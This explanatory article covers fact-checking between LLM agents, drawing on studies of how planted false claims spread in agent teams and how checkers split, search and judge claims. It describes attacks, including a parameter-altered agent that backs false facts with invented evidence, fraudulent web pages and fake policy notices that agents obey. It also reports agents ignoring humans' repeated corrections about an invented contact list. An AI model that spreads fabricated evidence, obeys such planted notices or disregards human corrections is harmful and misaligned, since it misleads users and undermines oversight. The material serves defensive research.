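# Fact-checking tools as a defence in communication between LLM agents, and their limits against persuasive misinformation

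## What it means to fact-check messages between AI agents

Fact-checking between AI agents means looking up evidence for or against the factual statements that one AI program sends to another, and correcting the false ones before the receiving program acts on them. It became a research topic once developers began to connect programs that run on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that one program's output becomes the next one's input. If one program accepts a false statement, the others may build on it, and the original error can be hard to find by the time a person reads the result.

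### Agents and their messages

An LLM agent is a large language model that acts on a task, with instructions, memory and often tools such as web search. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, carries it out with its tools, observes the result, and plans again. This loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot that answers one question and stops. At each turn the model works from a single body of text, its context, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or tool results it has received.

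A multi-agent system is several LLM agents that work on a task by exchanging messages. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the system behind the research feature of the company's chatbot, Claude. A lead agent breaks a user's question into parts and creates subagents, which search the web at the same time, each in its own context. The lead agent then combines their findings and decides whether it needs more. It works from the subagents' condensed reports because everything they read may not fit in one context. This is also a weakness, because if a subagent has relied on a bad page, the lead agent sees only a sentence that looks reliable.

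Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, represent such a system as a graph, with an arrow from agent A to agent B wherever A's output goes into B's context. They count B as having adopted a false claim if B's output either states the claim or relies on it without stating it, so that the conclusion would not hold without the claim. Suppose A wrongly reports that a project needs version 2 of the software library pandas. B might repeat this in a summary, or write code that runs only with version 2. Searching B's output for the false statement would catch the error in the summary but not in the code.

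Teams of agents are less common than the research literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were connecting agents to one another on purpose. The main exception was coding assistants that start worker agents for sub-tasks, though agents that serve different employees can also affect one another through a shared document or calendar.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

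In this literature, a counterfactual claim is a specific statement that contradicts an established fact, not a statement about what might have happened. *Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the study that opened the subject, took its counterfactual claims from two collections that pair facts from Wikipedia with wrong answers of the same type. For example, one claim changes Kenny Lofton's professional sport from baseball to football, and another changes Bernard Rubin's cause of death from tuberculosis to stomach cancer. Such claims are about as easy to check as any, because they are short and a public source settles them. Messages between working agents are usually messier. One sentence can hold several statements, so many checkers start by splitting a message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that can be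 true or false by themselves.

An agent that receives the Lofton claim might test it against its parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training. This takes no extra work, but the knowledge has gaps, stops at the date of training, and may conflict with the context, in which case the model has to choose between them. The agent could instead use retrieval, which means searching a document collection or the web for text that bears on the claim. A fact-checker is software that takes a claim, retrieves evidence in this way and returns a verdict.

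Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, divide fact-checking into finding sources that bear on the claim and deciding what those sources establish. Errors in the two tasks need different fixes, because more careful reading can't recover a decisive passage that the search missed, and a second search won't correct the model's misreading of a passage it already has.

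Finding the passage can also be hard because it may not mention the claim's subject. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 185,445 claims for testing checkers against Wikipedia, gives the example "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The sentence that refutes it describes Kauai as the oldest Hawaiian island and does not mention Fiji.

FEVER is also a source of the three verdicts that most of this work uses: supported, refuted, and not enough evidence. Thorne and colleagues gave the last of these a stricter meaning than people tend to assume. Their annotators were to choose it only when no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle the claim either way. For "Shakira is Canadian", a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer was not sufficient to refute the claim, because a person can hold two citizenships. By the same standard, a page that calls Lofton a baseball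 player does not quite refute the claim that he plays football, since some athletes have played both. Designers have to decide how much common sense a checker may add to its evidence, and their choice changes the verdict on some claims.

A verdict of "not enough evidence" therefore depends on both the claim and the documents the checker can search. A true message about yesterday's sales figures will get that verdict from any checker that can only search Wikipedia. Sources may also legitimately disagree about claims from real public debate, so *AVeriTeC* (2023), a set of 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the web, adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Pavlíček and colleagues' checker can also return this fourth verdict, but they merge it with "not enough evidence" when they test on Wikipedia claims.

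### Contradicting the world, or contradicting the evidence

So far "false" has meant false about the world, but agents also make a kind of error that a search engine cannot detect. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of both kinds. A model that credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone makes a factuality error, because the claim contradicts real-world facts. A faithfulness error contradicts the text the model was given, as when a passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa and the model summarises this as "mountain ranges of central Africa".

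A message can be true without being faithful to its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test of machine-written summaries, the passage states that water has a smell, so a summary that says water is odorless is true but unfaithful. A message can also be faithful but false, as when an agent accurately reports what it read on a false web page. This second case is probably more dangerous for a team of agents.

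Xie and colleagues apply the distinction to messages between agents. They include an agent's instructions, the messages it has received, its tool results and any documents it has retrieved in the evidence it must be faithful to. If an agent writes "according to the log, all tests passed" and the log shows two failures, only someone with the log can establish that the claim is false. A checker with web access but no log would have to return "not enough evidence". The same checker would accept the claim about odorless water, which is a mistake if the task was to report what the passage said. So a designer has to decide what the checker may read as well as how well it should search, because fact-checking tools that consult only outside sources can catch only some of the errors in a message.

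### Where a false claim comes from

Some false claims are honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of the agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The agents spent four days searching for the list, even though humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

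Other false claims enter through text that an agent retrieves. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) describes a website that sells airline tickets and promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. If the promise is a lie, an agent shopping for cheap flights may send its user's money to a fraudster. Security tools for agents mostly look for hidden commands in web pages, and this page contains none. The wording doesn't reveal the lie either, because true and false claims generally look alike. In a simulation with 60 invented cases, Schlichtkrull had 19 models act as a research agent that decides whether to pass a retrieved document on to its user. Without protection, the models passed on between 62% and 98% of the planted material. The simulation used single agents, so it did not test what a second agent would have done with the result.

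An agent can also be compromised before it joins a conversation. In Ju and colleagues' scenario, an attacker alters a model's internal parameters, then brings the agent to a shared platform, where it joins a group chat in which every agent can read every message. The platform gives it the same harmless instructions as the others, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. The agent behaves normally, except that its parametric knowledge now encodes Lofton as a football player, and the attacker has trained it to support its answers with long paragraphs of evidence, whether or not that evidence exists.

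The problems a checker faces depend on where a claim came from. Public sources contain nothing about an invented contact list. A fraudulent web page may turn up again in the checker's own search. A compromised agent supplies evidence with its claim, and a checker that reads the message reads that evidence too. Identifying the compromised agent and ignoring it may not be enough to solve this last problem. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), a study of agents that pool scattered pieces of evidence, found that honest agents may go on relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left the group. The checker then has to assess the claim itself, because the agent sending it is honest.

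### The guardian-agent proposal

Ju and colleagues found that unaltered agents in their simulation ended up giving the planted false answer in 22% to 51% of cases. As a defence, they suggested that platforms add "guardian" agents to watch the conversation. A guardian would compare what the other agents say with trusted external databases and, when it found something suspicious, start a dialogue to clarify and correct it. They named FacTool as a tool for this checking. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *FACTOOL*, had built it to extract claims from a chatbot's answer and label each one with the help of tools such as web search. Ju and colleagues also suggested instructing ordinary agents to examine new information more critically.

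Ju and colleagues suggest the guardian as a direction for later studies, in the discussion at the end of their paper, and did not test it. The proposal assumes that FacTool, which was built to examine the output of a single model, would suit this role. FacTool labels claims only as true or false and has no label for claims with too little evidence. Schlichtkrull, who also argues that agents need fact-checking as a defence, points out that an agent must have a defined behaviour for when it finds no evidence. Blocking every such claim could bring ordinary work to a halt, while letting them all pass would offer little protection. The proposal also assumes that the other agents will accept a correction. In AI Village, the agents kept looking for the list even after humans had repeatedly given them the right correction.

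The usefulness of fact-checking messages between agents depends first on whether a checker can catch false claims, and on how many true claims it wrongly rejects. It also depends on how retrieval-based checking fails, especially under deliberate attack. An attacker may try to get a false claim judged true, which researchers call evasion, or a true claim judged false, which they call sabotage. The attacker can reword the claim, fabricate evidence, or plant pages where the checker will search. Some claims also have no public source to check against.

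Some experiments run a live team of agents and report an infection rate, the share of agents or of final outputs that have adopted a given false claim. Many more test a checker alone on a list of claims with known answers, sometimes giving it gold evidence (the correct evidence for each claim) so that retrieval cannot fail. A checker's score on such a test can overstate or understate how well it would protect a team. A checker that catches nine false claims in ten may do little good if the tenth gets through early and every agent repeats it. But a checker may also do better than its score, because a claim that agents keep repeating comes up for checking several times. Pavlíček and colleagues found that the same checker can return different verdicts on identical requests, so it may catch a claim it missed earlier.

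## How far a false claim spreads when nothing checks it

A false claim can spread only if it convinces the agent that receives it, and language models are often easy to convince. Ju and colleagues tested this on single agents before they ran their group chats, asking three small open models (Vicuna 7B, LLaMA 3 8B and Gemma 7B) about 1,000 facts. Vicuna gave the planted false answer 1.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the question, 47.7% when the prompt also stated the false answer without support, and 87.1% when the prompt included evidence that Vicuna itself had invented for it.

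Invented evidence made less difference to the other two models. LLaMA 3 accepted 75.7% of false answers without evidence and 90.6% of those with it, while Gemma accepted about 96% in both cases. On a second collection of 1,000 facts, LLaMA 3 accepted slightly fewer false answers with evidence than without. Invented evidence therefore seems to matter most for a model that would otherwise resist false answers, and of the three, only Vicuna resisted much.

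One likely reason is that the models did not know the facts. Without any hints, Vicuna answered about half the questions in the first collection correctly and Gemma a third. On the second collection, none of the three models reached 25%. An agent that doesn't know the answer can't check the one it receives against its own knowledge. The results may therefore overstate the danger for stronger models, at least for facts those models know. They probably don't overstate it for facts that no model could have learned in training, such as yesterday's sales figures.

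*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on larger models: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. The test used 1,142 questions from existing tests of commonsense reasoning, moral judgement and factual knowledge. For each question, Llama-3.3 wrote a short false statement that pointed to a wrong answer. A single agent then answered the question with this statement in its prompt, presented as extra information with no warning that it might be false. Its accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

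The harm came from false content relevant to the question. Becker and colleagues also tested true text about something else, false text written for a different question, and meaningless filler, but these typically lowered scores by at most 0.06. The harm also depended on which model wrote the false statement. Llama-3.3's score on the commonsense questions fell by about 0.33 when GLM-4.7 or GPT-OSS wrote it, roughly twice as much as when Llama-3.3 wrote its own. The range of 0.12 to 0.43 therefore comes from the least harmful of the three writers.

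The style of a false statement had little effect on how often it led to wrong answers. Llama-3.3 also rewrote each false statement in eight ways, among them clickbait, rumour, propaganda and conspiracy theory, which brought the collection to 10,278 passages. Compared with the plain statement, each style multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by between 0.67 and 1.28, where 1 would mean no difference. This seems inconsistent with Vicuna's jump from 47.7% to 87.1%, but Ju and colleagues added reasons to a bare answer, whereas Becker and colleagues mostly changed the tone of a statement that the prompt already presented as information. If tone matters this little, a filter that looks for manipulative language would miss many harmful claims, because plainly worded claims can do as much damage.

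### What happens in a group

In Ju and colleagues' main experiment, five agents with randomly assigned personalities discussed a fact for three rounds, with the altered agent speaking first. By the end, the four unaltered agents gave the false answer in 38% to 51% of cases on the first collection of facts, depending on the model, and in 22% to 43% on the second. These rates are lower than in the single-agent test, where the prompt contained the false answer and no other views.

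The false answer spread even without the training that made the altered agent back up its answers at length. Adding that training raised adoption of it by 14 to 19 percentage points for Vicuna, but only by 2 to 4 points for the other models. This fits the single-agent results, in which evidence swayed Vicuna the most.

When the researchers reworded the question, the share of unaltered Vicuna agents that gave the false answer dropped from 42% to 27% on the first collection, and the share of Gemma agents dropped from 51% to 29%. Many of these agents had apparently picked up the false answer to one particular wording without applying it more widely. On the second collection, rewording made little difference.

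The altered agent also gave the false answer less often after talking to the others. Alone, the altered Vicuna gave it to 98.6% of the questions in the first collection. After talking to four unaltered agents, it did so for 62.7%. Larger groups seem to have resisted the false claims better. With Vicuna, adoption among the unaltered agents was 46% in a group of two and 29% in a group of ten. Adoption grew with each round of conversation. Harmful or insulting versions of the claims reached only 10% to 18% of unaltered agents, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training. A false claim may keep spreading after a chat ends if agents store the conversation and retrieve the claim later.

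### Why debate looks more robust than it is

These group results don't show whether discussion itself protects the agents. Four honest agents might talk the fifth out of its error, or they might just outnumber it. Becker and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these two effects.

Researchers had three agents debate a question and gave the same false statement to none, one, two or all three of them. No agent was told to deceive. In one version the agents voted after the third turn, and in another, called consensus, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's. For comparison, the same model answered the question three times independently, and the majority answer won. The researchers gave the false statement to the same number of independent copies as debating agents, which makes this an exposure-matched baseline. Because both groups received the same amount of misinformation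 and only one debated, a difference in accuracy points to the effect of debate.

For these debates, the researchers used only statements that two other models had judged properly misleading, so the numbers apply to unusually effective misinformation. The table shows Llama-3.3's accuracy on the moral questions.

| Agents that read the false statement | Debate, then vote | Debate, last speaker decides | Majority of three independent answers |
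|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 91.2% | 89.5% |
| One | 80.7% | 67.5% | 87.7% |
| Two | 56.1% | 56.1% | 35.1% |
| Three | 43.3% | 49.4% | 32.2% |

One misled agent lowers the accuracy of debate by about ten points (first column). Three copies that never talk lose less than two points, because two honest answers outvote one wrong answer, an effect Becker and colleagues call dilution. Across all models and tasks, debate with one misled agent was never significantly better than the majority vote of independent copies. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting, because the misled agent could persuade the others.

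Once most of the agents had read the false statement, debate usually helped, beating the majority answer of agents working independently by up to 24 points under voting and 29 under consensus. Llama-3.3 on the commonsense questions was an exception, where debate remained worse. When all three agents had read the statement, the group still ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had not read it. A developer who adds more agents as a safeguard is mostly adding votes, which help only while the agents' errors are independent and will be wrong too if every agent reads the same false claim.

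Becker and colleagues also tracked how the wrong answer spread through debates with one misled agent. That agent stated the intended wrong answer in its first turn in 30% to 64% of debates. Uninformed agents that disagreed with it switched to its answer by the next turn in 10% to 32% of cases. Agents switched to an uninformed peer's answer more often, in 26% to 71% of cases, partly because such a peer was usually right. The misled agent was therefore rather unpersuasive, but it influenced the group because it disagreed far more often than anyone else, and each disagreement was another chance to change someone's answer.

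Speaking order had a large effect. Other agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of disagreements when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Under consensus, the last speaker also decided the group's answer. Ju and colleagues, however, found that moving their altered agent from first to last reduced final adoption from 42% to 31% for Vicuna and from 51% to 22% for Gemma, but raised it for LLaMA 3. Random order was worst for all three models.

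The two measurements may be compatible. Becker and colleagues count only agents that still disagreed at the end of the first turn, so they leave out any peer that an early speaker convinced during that turn. Ju and colleagues count every agent that holds the false answer at the end, including those early converts. Either way, no speaking position looks safe enough for a guardian agent to ignore.

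### A model of how claims spread

In a debate, every agent works on the same question, so an honest agent has its own answer to compare with the false one. But many working teams divide the task. For example, one agent writes a specification, a second turns it into code, and a third tests the code. The other agents have no specification of their own to compare with the first agent's, so their presence does little to dilute a false claim in it.

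Xie and colleagues describe spread in such teams with a model much like those used for epidemics. Its main quantities are two probabilities. An agent that reads one message carrying the claim adopts the claim in the next round with probability β (beta). An agent that has adopted the claim drops it in a given round with probability δ (delta), whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

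Let sⱼ be the probability that agent j currently holds the claim. A message from j then passes the claim to agent i with probability β·sⱼ, and fails to do so with probability 1 − β·sⱼ. If i reads messages from several agents, and each has an independent chance of convincing it, the probability that all of them fail is the product of the separate failure probabilities. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

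fᵢ = 1 − ∏ (1 − β·sⱼ),

where the product runs over every agent j whose output i reads. Suppose β is 0.37. One agent that certainly holds the claim convinces its reader with probability 0.37, but four such agents convince the same reader with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84. Repetition by several agents makes adoption much more likely even though none of them has added any evidence.

An agent can hold the claim in the next round either because it held it already and did not drop it, or because it did not hold it and has now adopted it. Adding the two cases gives

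sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)·fᵢ.

Early on, when hardly any agent holds the claim, this becomes simpler. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is close to 1, and the chance that two senders both convince the same reader is negligible, so fᵢ is roughly β times the sum of the senders' probabilities. Xie and colleagues record who reads whom in a grid of ones and zeros, the matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i reads agent j. The probabilities for the whole team, written as a list s, then follow

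s(next) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the list unchanged.

Whether the claim grows depends on how strongly the graph multiplies it as messages circulate. The measure of this is the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. If five agents all read one another, ρ(A) is 4, the number of agents that each one reads. If a central agent exchanges messages with four workers who do not read each other, it is 2. In the long run, each round multiplies the claim's presence by about (1 − δ) + β·ρ(A). The claim grows if this factor is above 1, which means

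β·ρ(A) > δ.

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random codeword and tracked which outputs contained it over five rounds. When all five agents read one another, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. In the fitted model, the number of agents carrying the codeword initially grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round, and 98% of agents carry it by the end.

In the model, a checker can help in two ways. Blocking false claims before they arrive lowers β, and persuading agents to drop claims they have already adopted raises δ. With the codeword figures, a checker that only blocked messages would have to stop more than 98% of transmissions to bring β·ρ(A) below δ. A short task needs less blocking. A checker that stopped 90% would reduce growth to about 12% per round, so the claim's presence would less than double in five rounds, although in a long-running team it would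 have much more time to grow.

These calculations should be treated with some caution. A random codeword has no meaning, so agents had no reason to reject it as false, and the experiment measured only copying. When Xie and colleagues later fitted the model to logs of actual false claims, the fit was rougher, with an average squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of around 17 percentage points in the share of agents affected. The model also assumes that β and δ stay constant, although an agent may well become more or less sceptical during a task.

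The growth condition can also fail outright. In a one-way chain, where each agent passes its work to the next, no message returns to an earlier agent, so the spectral radius is zero. The condition therefore predicts that a claim cannot grow, however persuasive it is. Yet in Xie and colleagues' five-agent chain, the codeword reached 92% of agents. Four successful hand-offs are enough for a claim to reach everyone in such a chain, even if it never circulates. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic and warn that it is not a "calibrated risk predictor". It explains why dense networks amplify claims, but a developer should not read a low value as a sign of safety.

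### Infection in working frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested six common frameworks (software packages for building agent teams). They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved, then counted how many agents relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent relied on the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, the final rate was 89.2%. The teams had only three or four members, and each included a reviewer or quality-control agent, which did not reliably stop the error.

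This was a demanding test, because the researchers placed the notice in the agent's own instructions. An agent is supposed to follow its instructions, so it had less reason to doubt the notice than a message from another agent. The result shows how readily the other agents build on an error once one agent has accepted it, but it is weaker evidence of how easily an outsider could introduce the error.

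In teams with a central coordinator, the spread depended heavily on who first held the false notice. When the coordinator held it, it reached the whole team in both LangGraph and CrewAI. When an ordinary worker held it, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If a developer can check only some messages, the coordinator's are an obvious choice. In LangGraph, most of the team had adopted the error by the second step, so checking only the finished product would be too late to stop the spread.

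In a separate experiment that was closer to an attack, the researchers inserted a single false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the team's final output. The tasks were data analysis, mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task and wording. The bare claim affected almost no final outputs in most settings, but it affected 46.7% of them for MetaGPT on the mathematics problems.

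The results were very different when the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy. The claim then affected 85% to 100% of final outputs in every framework except CrewAI, where the range was 32% to 52%. When the message presented it as urgent security news, the range was 33% to 47% in CrewAI and 77% to 100% in the other frameworks. LangGraph also uses a central coordinator but came close to 100% under both framings, so the shape of the network cannot explain CrewAI's better results. Xie and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences in how the frameworks route and coordinate messages.

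This need not contradict Becker and colleagues' finding that style hardly matters. A false answer written as a rumour or as propaganda is still a statement about the question, whereas a policy notice tells the agent how to do its job, and the agent may comply without assessing whether the notice is true. Such notices are especially hard for fact-checking tools to handle. A notice may rest on a false factual claim, but the agent is responding to its apparent authority, and public sources are unlikely to list a company's internal rules.

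### Errors that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a false claim and gave it to at least one agent. Ordinary mistakes may spread differently. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of two or three agents writing about ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers before writing an updated one. The researchers split each answer into atomic claims and scored its error from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a language model's judgement.

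Errors shrank along the three-agent chains, where the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. When individual claims passed from one agent to the next, 35% of the transitions corrected an error, 21% preserved one, and only 7% made one worse.

Part of the improvement probably came from a change of model. Judging by the published averages, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in these chains, and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest error score of the models tested, always wrote the third. But reading earlier answers also seems to have helped. Jamshidi and colleagues tried other orders, and when GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it wrote first.

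The chains' overall factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three agents. In about 15% of transitions, the next agent deleted a claim or "corrected" one that was already right. A team without a checker can thus remove many of its own mistakes and still lose true information.

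## Building the checker: from message to claim, evidence and verdict

Most fact-checkers for machine-written text follow a procedure called decompose-then-verify. A language model splits the text into claims, a search looks for evidence on each claim, and a model compares the two. Three tools from 2023 and 2024 set this pattern. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of a chatbot's biography of a person had support in Wikipedia. FacTool (Chern and colleagues, 2023) searched the web instead and also covered code, arithmetic and citations. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) reused FActScore's instructions for splitting text and added steps to suit other subjects, according to *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024). All three tools graded finished answers, where a wait of a minute or two does little harm, but a team of agents that must wait for every verdict has less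 time to spare.

Suppose a research agent sends this message to an agent that is choosing speakers for a sports event:

> Kenny Lofton grew up in East Chicago, Indiana, and played basketball for the University of Arizona. He then became a professional football player and joined Cleveland in a trade in December 1991. He would be an inspiring speaker.

The facts are right except for the football. Lofton's profession was baseball, and the team in Cleveland was the city's baseball club.

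### Splitting the message

Checking whole sentences takes the fewest searches, but the second sentence contains a real trade and an invented profession, so the checker must either accept the error or reject the real trade along with it. Min and colleagues found that the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.

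Atomic claims avoid this problem. The message contains four: Lofton grew up in East Chicago, he played basketball for Arizona, he became a professional football player, and he joined Cleveland in December 1991. It's less clear where splitting should stop. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could be divided all the way down to "California exists". A splitter that goes too far could turn the football claim into "Lofton became a professional athlete" and "Football is a sport". Both are true, so splitting would remove the error before the checker searched for evidence.

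The tools differ a lot in how finely they split text into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran several of them with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. The DnD method produced 27,717 claims, 11% of which did not follow from the text. VeriScore, Song and colleagues' successor to SAFE, produced 7,420. Nearly all of these followed from the text, but they covered only 56% of its verifiable details. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own tool, covered 88% with 12,406 claims, though they also designed the measure, which may favour it somewhat. For a guardian agent, low coverage is probably a worse fault than claims that don't follow from the text, because any detail missing from the claims reaches the next agent unchecked.

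The best claim size may also depend on the model that does the checking. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) measures a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a single fact scores 0 and a four-fact sentence scores 2. Its method trains a small component to choose how far to split claims, without changing the checker's other models.

### Restoring the context

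A claim such as "He then became a professional football player" doesn't identify anyone once it is taken out of the message. FActScore left such pronouns in place, which mattered less when every text was a biography of a known person. FacTool prompts the extracting model to replace unclear pronouns as it splits the text into claims. SAFE revises each claim in a separate model call. VeriScore avoids that call by showing the extracting model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes repairing claims after splitting, either with a program that matches pronouns to names or with a language model that adds the missing context.

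Replacing a pronoun with only a surname can mislead the checker more than leaving the pronoun in place. If the claim becomes "Lofton became a professional football player", a search may return James Lofton, a receiver in the Pro Football Hall of Fame, and the checker would mark the falsehood as supported. In a similar example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the claim "Miller has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a search might find a man named Miller who designs buildings.

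One proposed test for whether a claim has enough context is to check it twice, first as it stands and then with all the context put back, using a fresh search each time. The missing context matters if the verdict changes. By this test, "the court" is clear enough in a claim about the decision to halt the Florida recount and secure George W. Bush's presidency, since only one court fits, but "Lofton" alone would fail.

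Restoring context can also introduce errors. "Joined Cleveland" doesn't name the team, and the words before it suggest football. A model relying on the message might write "joined the Cleveland Browns", which turns a true claim into a false one. If it instead used background knowledge about Lofton to change "football" to "baseball", the checker would approve a claim that wasn't in the message.

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, guard against this kind of silent correction by instructing the extracting model in their checker, HallDetect, to copy claims word for word. But copied claims keep their pronouns and can lose the words those pronouns refer to, a problem the researchers identify as the pipeline's main bottleneck. Claimify tries to combine the benefits of copying and rewriting by putting inferred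 words in brackets, so that a later step can treat them as less reliable.

Claimify labels a sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" if readers would probably disagree about its meaning, and then drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has a similar option. A guardian that uses such a splitter should report the dropped sentence as unchecked, because other agents could easily mistake the absence of a warning for approval. The checker also needs to know when the agent wrote the message, because searching for a claim about "last winter" is useless without that date.

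### Deciding what to check

The last sentence of the Lofton message is an opinion, so a search can't settle it. FActScore and SAFE still extract claims from such sentences. SAFE then runs a relevance check, but Song and colleagues found that this check also removed claims that a search could have settled. It was also slow, taking 35 minutes to process 100 claims one at a time with GPT-4.

VeriScore extracts only claims about an event or a state that an outside source could confirm. It leaves out opinions, advice, instructions, hypotheticals and personal experiences. Song and colleagues asked three annotators whether VeriScore's or SAFE's list had more verifiable claims and fewer unverifiable ones, and the annotators chose SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons. VeriScore's rule suits chatbot answers, but it could be risky for a team of agents. A filter that removes instructions might discard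 the false policy notices from Xie and colleagues' experiments before anyone checked the claims behind them.

*FIRE* (2024) instead has the model answer from parametric knowledge when it is confident about a claim and search only when it is not. This cut the average cost of model calls by a factor of 7.6 and the cost of searches by 16.5, with slightly better accuracy. A current model would probably recognise the Lofton error without searching. The saving depends on the model's confidence being accurate, though. If the model is confident but wrong, it skips the search that could have corrected the mistake.

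### Writing queries and searching

VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query, while FacTool has a model write two queries per claim. SAFE refines its query as results come in, and Metropolitansky and Larson's reconstruction of this step uses five queries and keeps the top three results from each. The wording of a query can bias the evidence it returns. For example, "Kenny Lofton professional football" favours pages that mention football more than the neutral "Kenny Lofton professional career" does. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a checker has to look for evidence against a claim as well as for it, which general search agents do not learn to do.

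The next choice is where to search. FActScore searches only Wikipedia, while FacTool, SAFE and VeriScore use Google. A closed collection gives repeatable results and lets the developer vet the sources, but it will lack the latest news. For well-documented subjects, the difference may be small. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, and the numbers of supported and unsupported claims per answer correlated with the original results at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

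A checker can also combine stored facts with web search. The system in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) starts with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, and searches the web only if the graph doesn't provide enough evidence. A link from Lofton to baseball would quickly give the checker a lead on the football claim.

Within a collection, the checker can search by keyword or by embedding. A keyword search scores each passage by the query words in it and gives rare words more weight. In the common TF-IDF method, a word adds

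(times it appears in the passage) × log(N / n),

where N is the number of passages in the collection and n the number that contain the word. Suppose that, out of a million passages, 100 contain "Lofton", 40,000 contain "football" and 50,000 contain "professional". With natural logarithms, one appearance of "Lofton" adds 9.2 points, "football" 3.2 and "professional" 3.0. A passage about Lofton that never mentions football therefore outranks a passage about some other professional football player. This is what the checker needs, though James Lofton's page would score well too.

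An embedding search uses a model to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then picks the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This can match "center fielder for Houston" to a question about someone's sport even if they share no words. It can also return a passage about a different athlete with a similar career, because the name is only one part of the meaning. FActScore uses embeddings, and Chen, He and Li (2026) also use them in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* when they search a fixed collection. They cite earlier work in which checkers built on LLM agents held up well with different search methods, so the choice of method may matter less than the queries. Agents' messages often contain names, version numbers and error codes, which is a good reason to keep some keyword matching.

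The designer must also choose how much of each search result the checker reads. FacTool and VeriScore use the snippets that a search engine shows under each link. Snippets take little computation to process, but they can't show that something is missing from a page. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity, a chatbot with web search, 23% were errors that they could find only by reading the whole page, such as a claim that an actor was in a film that the actor's page doesn't list. The football claim is of this type, because a biography of Lofton is unlikely to state that he never played professional football. *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a checker that rates the credibility of the sites it finds and then reads the full text of the highest-ranked credible one.

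### Comparing the claim with the evidence

With the context restored and full biographies to read, the four claims come out as follows.

| Claim | Query | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny Lofton grew up in East Chicago, Indiana | Kenny Lofton childhood hometown | Biographies place his childhood in East Chicago | Supported |
| Kenny Lofton played basketball for the University of Arizona | Kenny Lofton Arizona basketball | He was a guard on the university's team in the late 1980s | Supported |
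| Kenny Lofton became a professional football player after university | Kenny Lofton professional career | He played Major League Baseball from 1991 to 2007, and his biographies list no football career | Refuted |
| Kenny Lofton joined a Cleveland team in a trade in December 1991 | Kenny Lofton Cleveland trade December 1991 | The Houston Astros traded him to Cleveland's baseball team that month | Supported |

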